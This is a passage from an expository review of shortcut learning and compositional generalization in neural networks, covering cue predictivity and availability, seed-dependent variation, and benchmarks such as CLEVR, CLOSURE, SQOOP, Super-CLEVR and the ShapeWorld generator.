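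The same researchers also trained image networks on shapes with different colours and textures. When colour and shape both predicted the answer perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture both did, the networks represented shape more clearly than texture. Before any training, the researchers could already read colour from the networks most easily, then shape, then texture. The clearer representation of colour than shape also fits NS-VQA's use of colour to recognise shapes.

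Using a second cue can still be correct, because when two imperfect cues each carry some information, the statistically best rule may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as how much a network relies on the more available cue, minus how much the best possible classifier would. In their synthetic data, the intended cue was right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut less often. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the intended cue, and deeper networks showed a larger bias.

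They found the same effect with pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour was a cue and its size set how available the cue was. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too heavily on the larger shape even when the smaller one was the better predictor. They ran a more realistic test on Waterbirds, a collection of images of water birds and land birds, with the kind of bird matching the label 99 percent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of a mismatched background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, raised that accuracy again.

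Hermann and colleagues give an approximate theory of these results for very wide networks with two layers. In a network with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, the output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's strength in the input and $\mu$ is a number that grows with its predictivity. For example, a cue that is right 85 percent of the time outweighs one that is right 90 percent of the time once it is about 1.24 times as strong. In a purely linear network, a cue's strength does not affect how sensitive the output is to it.

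Linear networks can still learn shortcuts for other reasons. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks easy enough that they would be expected to ignore a misleading cue. They traced the classifiers' failures to geometric and statistical skews that the cue creates in the data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks trained on data in which most examples share a misleading cue. These networks learn the common cue faster, and it still strongly influences their output after training. A cue's frequency therefore matters as well as its strength. On real images, Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts were less predictive than the intended cues but more available.

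Predictivity also has a large effect. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They laid a texture over each photograph and varied how often the texture matched the class. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of six pretrained image networks, and on the raw pixels. The table shows averages in percent. "Same match rate" means the test images were made like the training images, and "conflict" means the texture always belonged to a wrong class.

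| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy, same match rate | Accuracy, conflict | Conflict answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (chance) | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 75 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 |

The in-distribution score rose to 100 percent while the ability to recognise the object without help from the texture collapsed. The last column is the most informative because it shows that the classifiers gave the specific wrong answer that the texture rule predicts. The sharpest drop came when the share of training images that followed the texture rule rose from 75 to 100 percent, which removed the last images that contradicted it.

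Park and colleagues also tested whether early training without the shortcut would keep a network from relying on it later. Two networks trained from scratch with uninformative textures scored 30.5 percent on average on the conflict images. After one more pass through training images with perfectly predictive textures, they scored 4.7 percent, and after 48 passes they scored zero.

### What more data changes

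Collecting more data of the same kind sometimes removes a shortcut and sometimes introduces one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the rule itself, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected length in bits, apart from a constant, is

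$$L(p) + N \cdot d(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule and $d(p)$ is the average cost of its errors per example. A complicated rule has a high fixed cost but may save a little on every example. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the intended rule is 1,000 bits longer than a shortcut and saves 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter description up to 10,000 examples, and the intended rule does beyond that.

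The same reasoning predicts that still more training data can make things worse. Marty and colleagues built a task in which networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. Each image also carried one of many small watermarks, which were highly predictive but had to be memorized one by one. The theory predicts that as the training set grows, networks will switch from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape in some settings, and from shape to the watermarks in others. The networks switched cues as predicted.

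This account treats the learner as an ideal compressor, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied predictivity and availability separately using strings of bits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden half of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make this rule harder to find, and wrong labels make it less predictive. Wrong labels harmed Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, less than they harmed plain multi-layer networks, but long strings harmed Transformers more. With a fixed number of training steps, adding more distinct examples could lower a Transformer's final accuracy because it learned more slowly. The Transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the plain networks and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

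Later work has also corrected some well-known claims about shortcuts. By 2020, many researchers believed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. The evidence came largely from images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead removed shape, texture or colour from images, and found that these networks rely mostly on local shape. A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, but the other cue may still contribute a lot when they agree.

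In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined each picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding information from the vehicle half in the most important features of such networks. A network may therefore learn something about a cue that has no visible effect on its answers.

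### Networks that differ only in their seed

The data and the architecture do not always favour one cue over another. When they don't, the cue a network learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data.

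They distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the test score. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information missing from the picture, so a network that ignores them will do worse on such images. Every well-trained network should therefore rely on them. With underspecification, networks trained in the same way score alike on the test split but differ on stress tests, which are designed to probe a particular behaviour.

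D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different seeds. The copies scored 75.9 percent on average on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

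McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training.

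The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose simple shortcuts. One such shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second, which fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across runs, where guessing would give 50. A run that scored zero gave the same answers as the word-overlap shortcut would. Results were fairly consistent in five of HANS's six main categories, so the seed made a large difference only for some abilities.

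D'Amour and colleagues reproduced this variation and found that the pretraining seed also matters. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues examined the weights of the 100 networks. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the runs that handled word overlap well and those that used the shortcut lie in separate "basins", which are regions of possible weights with low training error, separated by regions of higher error. This suggests that the runs had settled on different solutions, not just more or less accurate versions of the same one.

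However, seeds do not make a large difference everywhere. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.4 percent, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95 percent. But when he split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. The lucky seeds mostly just suited particular test images. The two exceptions Jordan found were unstable training and test data that differ from the training data, as they do in stress tests.

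The data also affects whether a seed that does well on one test set does well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often a computer can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer. Across seeds, results on two test sets were almost perfectly correlated for networks trained on handwritten digits, but the correlation was as low as 31 percent for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost.

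A few runs may miss an important kind of behaviour. If one seed in five produces a network that learns the intended rule, there is still a 33 percent chance that none of five runs will produce one ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

The run with the best test score may not do best on data from a different distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) compares networks trained on coloured handwritten digits, where colour is a misleading cue. Networks that scored higher in-distribution also scored higher out-of-distribution when few training labels were wrong, but scored lower out-of-distribution when many were. The positive relation returned when training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong labels.

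### When is a predictive cue legitimate?

These networks arguably did what they were trained to do, because nothing in the pictures of stars and moons indicated that shape mattered and location did not. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and if the task had been to sort pictures by location, shape would have been the shortcut.

Researchers also mean different things by a "spurious" cue. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024) surveys the literature and finds four standards: whether the cue is relevant to the task, whether it works on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it causes social or ethical harm. These standards can conflict. A medical network might use a reliable sign of disease that no doctor has noticed, and that cue could be very valuable even though a person would not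 use it. Similarly, Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than networks for everyday photographs do, and texture may well be good evidence of what covers the ground.

Context is often legitimate evidence too. Cows usually do stand on grass, and people recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings. Context becomes a problem when a network cannot recognise a cow without grass, such as one on a beach. Whether this matters depends on where someone plans to use the network. It clearly matters with the surgeons' ink marks, because a network meant to help with the diagnosis would see the lesion before anyone had marked it.

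The reply is weaker for diagnostic datasets, because their designers write down the intended rule. CLEVR's functional programs define what "left of" means for any two objects, including two in the same half of the image, so a network that only checks which half each object is in has not learned that relation.

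## Do models that solve CLEVR handle new questions and scenes made of the same parts?

CLEVR's functional programs can also answer many questions that are not in the dataset, because any sensible sequence of CLEVR's operations gives an answer on a suitable scene. A network that has learned the operations should therefore handle them in a new order. Researchers have tested this by recombining the phrases in the questions and by rearranging the objects in the scenes.

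### A gap in the templates

CLEVR questions can refer to an object by a plain description ("the red cube"), by its position relative to another object ("the cube left of the sphere"), or by a property it shares with another object ("the cube that is the same size as the sphere"). Bahdanau and colleagues call the phrases about shared properties matching expressions. They noticed that CLEVR's templates join spatial phrases with "and" or "or", nest them, and use them in comparison questions, but never do any of this with matching expressions. CLEVR's generator therefore can't produce questions that use matching expressions in these ways, even though such questions would contain only familiar words and operations.

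The benchmark CLOSURE fills this gap with seven tests of 3,600 questions each. The images come from CLEVR, so only the questions are new, whereas in the colour swap the objects changed. These are two of the tests, with examples that follow their templates:

- The "and" test joins a spatial phrase to a matching one: "What colour is the cube that is left of the sphere and is the same size as the cylinder?"
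- The comparison test uses a matching phrase to pick out one of the objects compared: "There is another cube that is the same size as the sphere; does it have the same colour as the cylinder?"

For each test, Bahdanau and colleagues also measured accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions, which use a spatial phrase where the CLOSURE questions use a matching phrase. Without this comparison, a low score might only mean that long questions are hard.

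They tested FiLM and MAC, which use no programs, and models in which a trained program generator first translates the question into a program. NS-VQA runs the program with hand-written code. Neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, also learn the program's operations. Each module is a small network that performs one operation and passes its output to the next module, and a classifier turns the last output into an answer.

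Training adjusts the modules together, using only the final answer, so nothing forces the "same size" module to produce an output that works with modules it was never connected to.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five or ten training runs. The module network is the design from Johnson and colleagues' 2017 paper. "Correct programs" means the researchers supplied the right program at test time.

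| Model | "And", closest CLEVR | "And", CLOSURE | Comparison, closest CLEVR | Comparison, CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 96.1 | 41.4 | 98.9 | 66.2 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 63.7 | 99.2 | 65.3 |
| NS-VQA | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Module network | 99.0 | 37.6 | 99.2 | 89.2 |
| Module network, correct programs | 99.0 | 64.9 | 99.2 | 90.7 |
| Vector-NMN | 98.1 | 32.5 | 99.4 | 95.3 |
| Vector-NMN, correct programs | 98.1 | 86.3 | 99.4 | 98.5 |

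Guessing gets 50 percent of the comparison questions right. Guessing would get about 36 percent on the "and" test if its questions asked about the four attributes equally often, so FiLM was barely better than guessing on that test. All the models did well on only one of the seven tests, scoring from 93 to 99 percent. The questions in that test put a spatial phrase inside a matching one.

The program generator was the only learned part of NS-VQA in this experiment, so all of NS-VQA's errors came from wrong programs. The module network's errors came from both its programs and its modules. Giving it correct programs raised its score on the "and" test from 37.6 to 64.9 percent. The remaining 34-point gap to its score on similar CLEVR questions must come from the modules. On a counting test with "or", it scored 44.8 percent with correct programs, compared with 94.4 percent on the closest CLEVR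 questions. This was surprising because modules are meant to be recombined.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules pass too much information to one another. In the 2017 design, each module outputs a full grid of feature maps, which may carry details that only the modules that usually follow it can use. They built a new module, Vector-NMN, that takes the image as input, applies a scale and shift as FiLM does, and outputs only the strongest response in each map. With correct programs, it was nearly as accurate as on CLEVR on every test except "and". Two intermediate designs that gave every module the image but kept the full grids did worse, which suggests that the improvement comes from the shorter output. The new modules don't improve the program generator, though, and with generated programs Vector-NMN scored only 32.5 percent on the "and" test.

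Results also varied a lot between runs. MAC's score on the "and" test had a standard deviation of 25 points. The original MAC code averaged 77.1 percent on that test, while the researchers' own version averaged 63.7. On the simpler "or" test, the original code did worse, at 57.8 percent against 75.2. Both versions scored far below their CLEVR level on these tests, but a single run of either could have given a very misleading estimate of the gap.

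This evidence counts against the claim that these models follow the intended rules, since the rule for "same size as" is the same wherever the phrase appears. It does not invalidate the CLEVR scores as measurements of accuracy on CLEVR's questions.

### Are impossible questions a fair test?

One could object that CLOSURE is unfair. The models saw no examples of "and" with a matching phrase during training, and the statistical argument for trusting a test score applies only when the test items come from the same source as the training data.

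Bahdanau and colleagues reply that language users need systematicity. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who pointed out that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who sees a model handle "the object that is the same size as the brown cube" will expect it to handle the phrase inside a longer question too. Natural training data almost never covers all sensible combinations evenly, so a model in use will be given new ones. The models also had very favourable conditions on CLEVR, with a large, balanced training set full of complex questions.

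This is good evidence against the claim that a model can answer every question built from CLEVR's parts, because CLOSURE's questions are built from those parts. It is weaker evidence about what the architectures could learn from slightly different data. To test that, the researchers added 36 examples from each test, 252 in all, to the CLEVR training set and trained the models further. They repeated each example 300 times so that the other questions would not outweigh it.

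MAC rose from 63.7 to 93.0 percent on the "and" test and from 65.3 to 80.7 percent on the comparison test. NS-VQA reached 100 percent on all seven tests when the new examples came with programs. Without them, it had to search for programs that gave the right answers, and it scored above 99 percent on six tests but 51 percent on the "and" test. On that test, it gave the right programs such a low probability that the search never tried them. The architectures can therefore learn most of these combinations from very few examples, even though they don't learn them from CLEVR alone.

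### How many combinations does training need?

In the earlier *Systematic Generalization* (2018), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues varied the number of combinations directly. Each small image in their dataset, SQOOP, contains five scattered letters or digits. Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are $36 \times 35 \times 4 = 5{,}040$ possible questions.

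For each first character, the training questions use only $k$ of the 35 possible partners, and the test uses the rest. Every training set has a million examples, so a smaller $k$ reduces variety without reducing the amount of data. When $k = 1$, the first character determines the second. If every training question that starts with "A" ends with "7", a network can ignore the second character and still answer correctly. The generator puts both characters in every image, even when the answer is "no", which blocks the easier shortcut of checking only whether they are present.

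With all 35 partners in training, FiLM and MAC made errors on fewer than 1 percent of questions. With one partner, FiLM's error rate was 34.7 percent and MAC's averaged 13.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. FiLM did badly in every run, but MAC's results varied widely, and 3 of its 15 runs had error rates of about 0.5 percent. In the successful runs, some of MAC's processing steps focused on the first character and others on the second.

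The way the modules were connected made an even larger difference to module networks. In a tree, one module receives the first character, another receives the second, and a third combines their outputs according to the relation. The third module can therefore learn "left of" without knowing which characters are involved. In a chain, the three modules run one after another. The tree was almost perfect even with one partner. The chain scored close to chance with one partner and still did badly with 18. But the chain performed well when training covered all the questions, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no difference between them.

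The researchers had chosen the tree themselves. When they let a network learn its own wiring from one partner per character, the result depended on the tree's initial probability. The error rate was 32 or 48 percent, depending on the type of module, when that probability was 10 percent, and below 0.5 percent when it was 90 percent.

Experiments on SQOOP suggested that a module network with the right layout generalizes systematically, but similar modules later failed on CLOSURE even with correct programs. Bahdanau and colleagues left the cause open. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) found that the SQOOP result also depends on the images. With five objects per image, two kinds of module network were nearly perfect. With two objects, characters appear together in fewer combinations, and a network with separate modules for different sub-tasks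 did significantly better than one without them.

### Rearranging the scene

A test can also keep the question and move the objects. Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, set this up as a game between two players. One player is a CLEVR model that answers questions. The other is a network that receives the scene description and the question, and moves objects to make the model answer wrongly.

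The second player may change only the objects' positions. In each new scene, the question's functional program must still give the original answer, and the objects must obey CLEVR's limits on spacing and on how much of an object can be hidden. The player earns 1 point for changing the model's answer from right to wrong and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if the scene is invalid. It has access to the model's answers but not its inner workings.

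Mouselinos and colleagues trained a new player for each batch of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions, with 30 runs per size. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent. MDETR is a pretrained Transformer that detects the objects a text refers to. The last model in the table receives the true list of objects instead of an image.

| Model | CLEVR | Average, batches of 10 | Average, batches of 1,000 | Worst batch of 10 |
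|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 72.1 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 28 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 93.8 | 48 |
| Relation network | 93.2 | 80.5 | 90.5 | 47 |
| Program generator with modules | 96.9 | 84.3 | 94.1 | 48 |
| Transparency by Design | 99.1 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 69 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 98.5 | 60 |
| Transformer with object list | 96.8 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 77 |

All the models except stacked attention had started at 100 percent in their worst batches. The drop is smaller in large batches, perhaps because one player has to learn to handle many more questions.

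The researchers also tried random rearrangements, up to 5,000 per question, and no model's accuracy fell by more than about half a percentage point. If FiLM's ordinary errors were scattered at random over arrangements, that many attempts would have produced a wrong answer to almost every question. The arrangements that make the models answer wrongly must therefore be rare, and the second player learned to find them.

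Three results suggest that the models' errors weren't simply due to the new scenes being harder to see. A separate object detector found the same objects and attributes before and after the changes. In a small test with 20 examples, people recognised in 91 percent of cases that the answer stayed the same after a rearrangement that had made a model answer wrongly. The strongest evidence comes from the Transformer with the object list, which doesn't process an image but still lost 7.5 points of accuracy in the batches of 10.

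These results support using CLEVR scores to estimate accuracy on new random scenes. They also show that the models do not reliably carry out the programs, because none of the changes altered the programs' answers. But the test is severe, since a system that followed the right rule with occasional errors would also fail against an opponent that searched for those errors. The small test with people does not show whether they would fail under such a search, because its scenes were chosen to fool networks rather than people.

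### Changing one factor at a time

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why accuracy falls. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, replaced CLEVR's simple shapes with 21 models of cars, buses, bicycles and other vehicles, and made versions of the dataset that vary one of four factors:

- *Visual complexity*: the vehicles are plain, have parts with different colours or materials, or have textures as well.
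- *Question redundancy*: the questions contain more or fewer unnecessary words, such as "large" and "behind the cyan car" when the scene holds only one bus.
- *Concept distribution*: all shapes, colours and materials are equally common, or a few dominate.
- *Concept composition*: colours are random, or some vehicles tend to have particular colours.

They trained models on one version, tested them on the others, and reported the average drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. Besides FiLM, MDETR and NS-VQA, they tested NSCL, which learns a representation of each concept while following a program. They also made a version of NS-VQA that uses the probabilities of its predictions about each object instead of only the most likely prediction.

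| Relative loss in percent | Visual complexity | Redundancy | Distribution | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 4.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| MDETR | 9.8 | 19.1 | 36.3 | 9.5 |
| NSCL | 15.6 | 0.9 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| NS-VQA | 17.5 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 11.4 |
| NS-VQA with probabilities | 12.9 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 7.0 |

No model is best on everything. FiLM seems the most robust to visual complexity, but it scored only 53 percent when trained and tested on the default version, so its accuracy had little room to fall. NS-VQA lost 17.5 percent on the same factor but was still far more accurate.

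The models differ most clearly in how they handle redundant wording. MDETR scored 90.4 percent when it was trained and tested on questions full of extra words, and 66.3 percent when the extra words were removed. NS-VQA stayed between 92 and 93 percent, which Li and colleagues attribute to its running each step separately. They also considered translating questions into programs nearly solved, with an accuracy above 99 percent on their questions. CLOSURE found that this step breaks down on new combinations of phrases, so the program-based models are robust to extra words but not to every change in wording.

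High scores on uneven data hid large weaknesses. NSCL scored 91 percent when a few concepts dominated both the training and test data, but only 61 percent on questions about the rare concepts.

The results on composition are harder to interpret because the test sets with skewed colours may also have contained textures. A model trained with random colours has seen every vehicle in every colour, so a test with skewed colours should contain no new combinations. Yet NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 92.8 to about 78 percent on such tests. With the same training, it scored 79.7 percent on textured vehicles, and the other models also scored about the same on both kinds of test. When trained on skewed colours and tested on random ones, NS-VQA lost less than one point, while MDETR lost about five.

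Li and colleagues used GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, to check the finding on redundancy. When they removed unnecessary steps from the questions, MDETR's accuracy fell at least twice as much as any program-based model's. But NS-VQA, one of the program-based models, was much less accurate than MDETR before the change, at 40 percent compared with 62.

### Tests with pretrained models

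Pretrained models tested in similar ways still show these gaps, despite training on far more images and text. In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained two small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion weights, on arithmetic questions about CLEVR scenes, then tested them on Super-CLEVR. After ordinary training on answers, the larger model scored 95.0 percent on the CLEVR questions, but its Super-CLEVR score fell from 42.1 to 33.9 percent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, gave 99.4 percent on CLEVR and 53.0 percent on Super-CLEVR.

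Some of the Super-CLEVR questions mixed addition and subtraction, which the training questions never did. On these, the larger model scored 8.0 percent after training on answers alone and 33.6 percent after training on worked reasoning steps. On familiar types of question, the two versions scored 42.5 and 45.3 percent. The worked steps helped mainly with new combinations, and both versions still had trouble with the vehicles. Tan and colleagues had no equivalent of CLOSURE's closest questions, so part of the gap between familiar and mixed questions may come from the extra arithmetic.

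In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) varied the combinations in the scenes, whereas SQOOP had varied them in the questions. They withheld 20 percent of all kinds of object and trained question-answering networks on 80, 40 or 20 percent, always with 40,000 images processed by pretrained image encoders. In scenes like CLEVR's but with richer textures, one network using the encoder DINOv2 scored 85.4 percent on the withheld objects after the most varied training and 55.4 percent after the least varied. Its in-distribution accuracy rose as training became less varied, because fewer kinds of object make an easier task.

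Better vision would not close this gap, because even a network that received the objects' true properties instead of an image scored barely 80 percent on the withheld objects after the least varied training, compared with nearly 100 percent after the most varied. Variety also mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied set as with 40,000 from the middle one.

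Kapl and colleagues mainly tested whether dividing an image into separate representations of its objects helps. With a small question-answering network and the middle level of training variety, this raised accuracy on the withheld objects from 58.8 to 71.1 percent. With a larger network, the gain was only 3 points, and with the most varied training it became a loss of 3 points.

Image networks with perfect in-distribution scores can also differ sharply on out-of-distribution data. In the CLEVR experiments in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), most networks scored 100 percent on in-distribution validation data but averaged anywhere from 25 to 99 percent on out-of-distribution validation data. Many of those averages had standard errors above 10 points, so a few more runs could change the ranking of the networks.

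## How does analysis across many configurations work, and what does it cost?

CLOSURE, SQOOP and Super-CLEVR each required researchers to build a new dataset. Alexander Kuhnle and Ann Copestake, at the University of Cambridge, proposed using a configurable generator instead, so that a researcher can produce new training and test data for every question about a network. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, recommended three changes to the usual practice:

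- Design test items to check the specific improvement that someone claims for a system, and don't rely on one supposedly representative set.
- Make the test data differ from the training data in ways that require the network to recombine what it has learned.
- Run at least some experiments on clean, artificial data, where hidden correlations are less likely.

Kuhnle's thesis developed these recommendations into a full method.

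### Testing an application and testing an ability

Kuhnle distinguishes evaluating an application from evaluating a capability. If a city wants software to estimate crowd sizes, it should test the software on photographs of crowds. The intended use determines what counts as a good score, and even a small improvement may be worth having. But if a researcher wants to know whether a network can count, crowd photographs are less suitable, because they test counting and recognising people together.

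The two purposes also need different kinds of data. A benchmark for comparing systems should stay the same for years, favour no particular design, and limit how often developers can test on it. Data for studying an ability should be easy to change, and it can target a suspected weakness of one model. Kuhnle argues that researchers have used single datasets for both purposes and for training, and that this has made the datasets worse at each.

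Kuhnle gives the VQA Dataset as an example. Researchers built models for it around quite different ideas, such as attention, memory and interchangeable modules, yet the models scored similarly. He thinks it unlikely that these ideas all helped equally with answering visual questions. A single overall score could not show where each one helped.

His alternative borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where programmers check each small function of a program separately. In Kuhnle's version, a unit test is one full configuration of a data generator. The method works as follows:

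1. The researcher states a hypothesis about one ability, such as "this architecture can learn to count up to five shapes".
2. Until experiments show otherwise, the researcher presumes that the network lacks the ability.
3. The researcher chooses a configuration that would reveal the ability, and generates training and test data from it.
4. The network trains on this data and either passes or fails.
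5. The researcher uses the result to form a narrower hypothesis and chooses the next configuration.

Kuhnle wants a network either to get nearly everything right or to score much lower. He doubts claims of a new ability that rest on a gain of 1 to 3 points, since a real ability should make a larger difference. He also doesn't mind if a network "overfits" a well-designed test, because it could only do so by learning the ability.

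In practice, the results are often less clear. Kuhnle tested networks on statements that join two descriptions with a word such as "and" or "if". All but the simplest network scored 73 to 74 percent, which is neither a pass nor close to chance.

One of Kuhnle's follow-up experiments shows how a result leads to the next test. On simple statements such as "There is a red square", most of the networks scored about 97 percent. Some shapes in the images partly covered others, which might have explained the remaining errors, so Kuhnle generated new data without overlaps. Accuracy rose to about 99 percent. On statements about two objects, the same change raised most networks' accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Overlaps therefore caused some of the errors, but far from all.

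### How ShapeWorld makes an item

Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *SHAPEWORLD*, introduced a generator that pairs images of coloured shapes with English statements. The network has to judge whether each statement is true of its image. The version in Kuhnle's thesis makes an item in six steps:

1. *Sample a world.* The program picks the number of objects, then gives each one a random shape, colour, shade, size, position and rotation. It rejects placements that would hide more than a quarter of a shape. Suppose the result is a red circle, a red cross, two yellow crosses and a yellow pentagon.
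2. *Draw it.* The program turns this list into an image of 64 by 64 pixels, usually with a black background.
3. *Choose the kind of statement.* Without using the list of objects, the program picks a pattern, such as "A [shape] is a [colour] [shape]". It also decides whether the statement will be false and, if so, which part will be wrong.
4. *Fill in the pattern.* The program takes shapes and colours from the world to make a true statement: "A circle is a red circle."
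5. *Make it false, if required.* The program changes one detail, here "red" to "yellow", and checks that the new statement is false. It is, because the only circle is red.
6. *Put it into English.* The program translates each part of the statement into a piece of a graph that represents its meaning, and joins the pieces. Software using a general-purpose grammar of English then turns the graph into a sentence.

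Changing only one detail makes false statements plausible. If the program had produced "A circle is a green square" for this world, a network could reject it just by noticing that the image contains nothing green.

The third step comes before the fourth to avoid another cue. An image is more likely to contain four shapes of any kind than four red squares, so if the program chose numbers based on the world, large numbers would tend to appear with vague descriptions and small numbers with specific ones.

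To check statements, ShapeWorld needs an exact definition of every phrase. Suppose one object is at horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, and another is at $x'$ and $y'$. The first counts as "to the left of" the second if

$$x' - x > \max(\varepsilon,\ |y' - y|),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. The horizontal distance must therefore exceed both the margin and the vertical distance. The claim counts as false if the first object is to the right of the second by more than $\varepsilon$. In all other cases, such as when one object is almost directly above the other, the program treats the claim as ambiguous and discards the item. This makes the correct answers very reliable, but the test then provides no information about borderline cases.

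The program also discards statements that are true or false whatever the image shows, such as "A square is a square".

Since the definitions apply to parts of sentences, the program can combine them into many different statements. Kuhnle and Copestake pointed out that CLEVR leaves out statements such as "At least half the triangles are red", although its categories for counting and comparing numbers seem to cover quantities. ShapeWorld has a separate instance type for such statements. Kuhnle also produced simple statements in Chinese by replacing the English grammar and the table that links each part of a statement to its piece of graph.

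### How to withhold a combination

ShapeWorld usually uses eight shapes and seven colours, which make 56 pairs. For most of the experiments in his thesis, Kuhnle withheld 13 of these pairs, including red squares, green triangles and blue circles, from the training images. He did this by giving the generator a list of pairs it could use only for test images.

Each dataset had 500,000 training items, 10,000 validation items and 10,000 test items. The validation items followed the same rules as the training items, but the test items could also contain the withheld pairs or numbers of objects that never occurred in training (5, 10 and 15). A lower score on the test set than on the validation set therefore reflects one or both of these changes. To find out which, the researcher has to score the items with each change separately or generate a test set with only one of the changes.

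### Checking the generator

A generator can also introduce shortcuts. To look for them, Kuhnle trained one network on only the images and another on only the statements. Without shortcuts, both should score about 50 percent. The image-only network did so on most datasets and never scored above 55. The text-only network scored around 60 percent on most datasets and never above 62, except on the logical dataset, which joins two simple statements with "and", "or", "if" or "if and only if". It scored higher there, so the other networks' 73 to 74 percent on that dataset is less impressive than it would be against a 50 percent baseline.

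Kuhnle traced most of the text bias to the withheld combinations. No training image contains a red square, but the program can still produce the phrase "red square" when it makes a statement false. In training, every simple statement that mentions a red square is therefore false, and a network can learn this without looking at any images.

A short calculation shows how much this cue is worth. In the dataset of simple existence statements, 7.5 percent of the validation items mention a withheld pair. Suppose half of all the statements are true, and a network answers "false" whenever it reads a withheld pair and "true" otherwise. It gets the 7.5 percent right and also every true statement, so it scores

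$$7.5 + 50 = 57.5 \text{ percent}.$$

This covers most of the gap between 50 percent and the 60 percent that the text-only network typically scored. In the logical dataset, 14.5 percent of the items mention a withheld pair, so the cue is available about twice as often. It is less reliable there, because "There is a red square or a circle is green" can be true without a red square. The text-only network got 88 percent of these items right.

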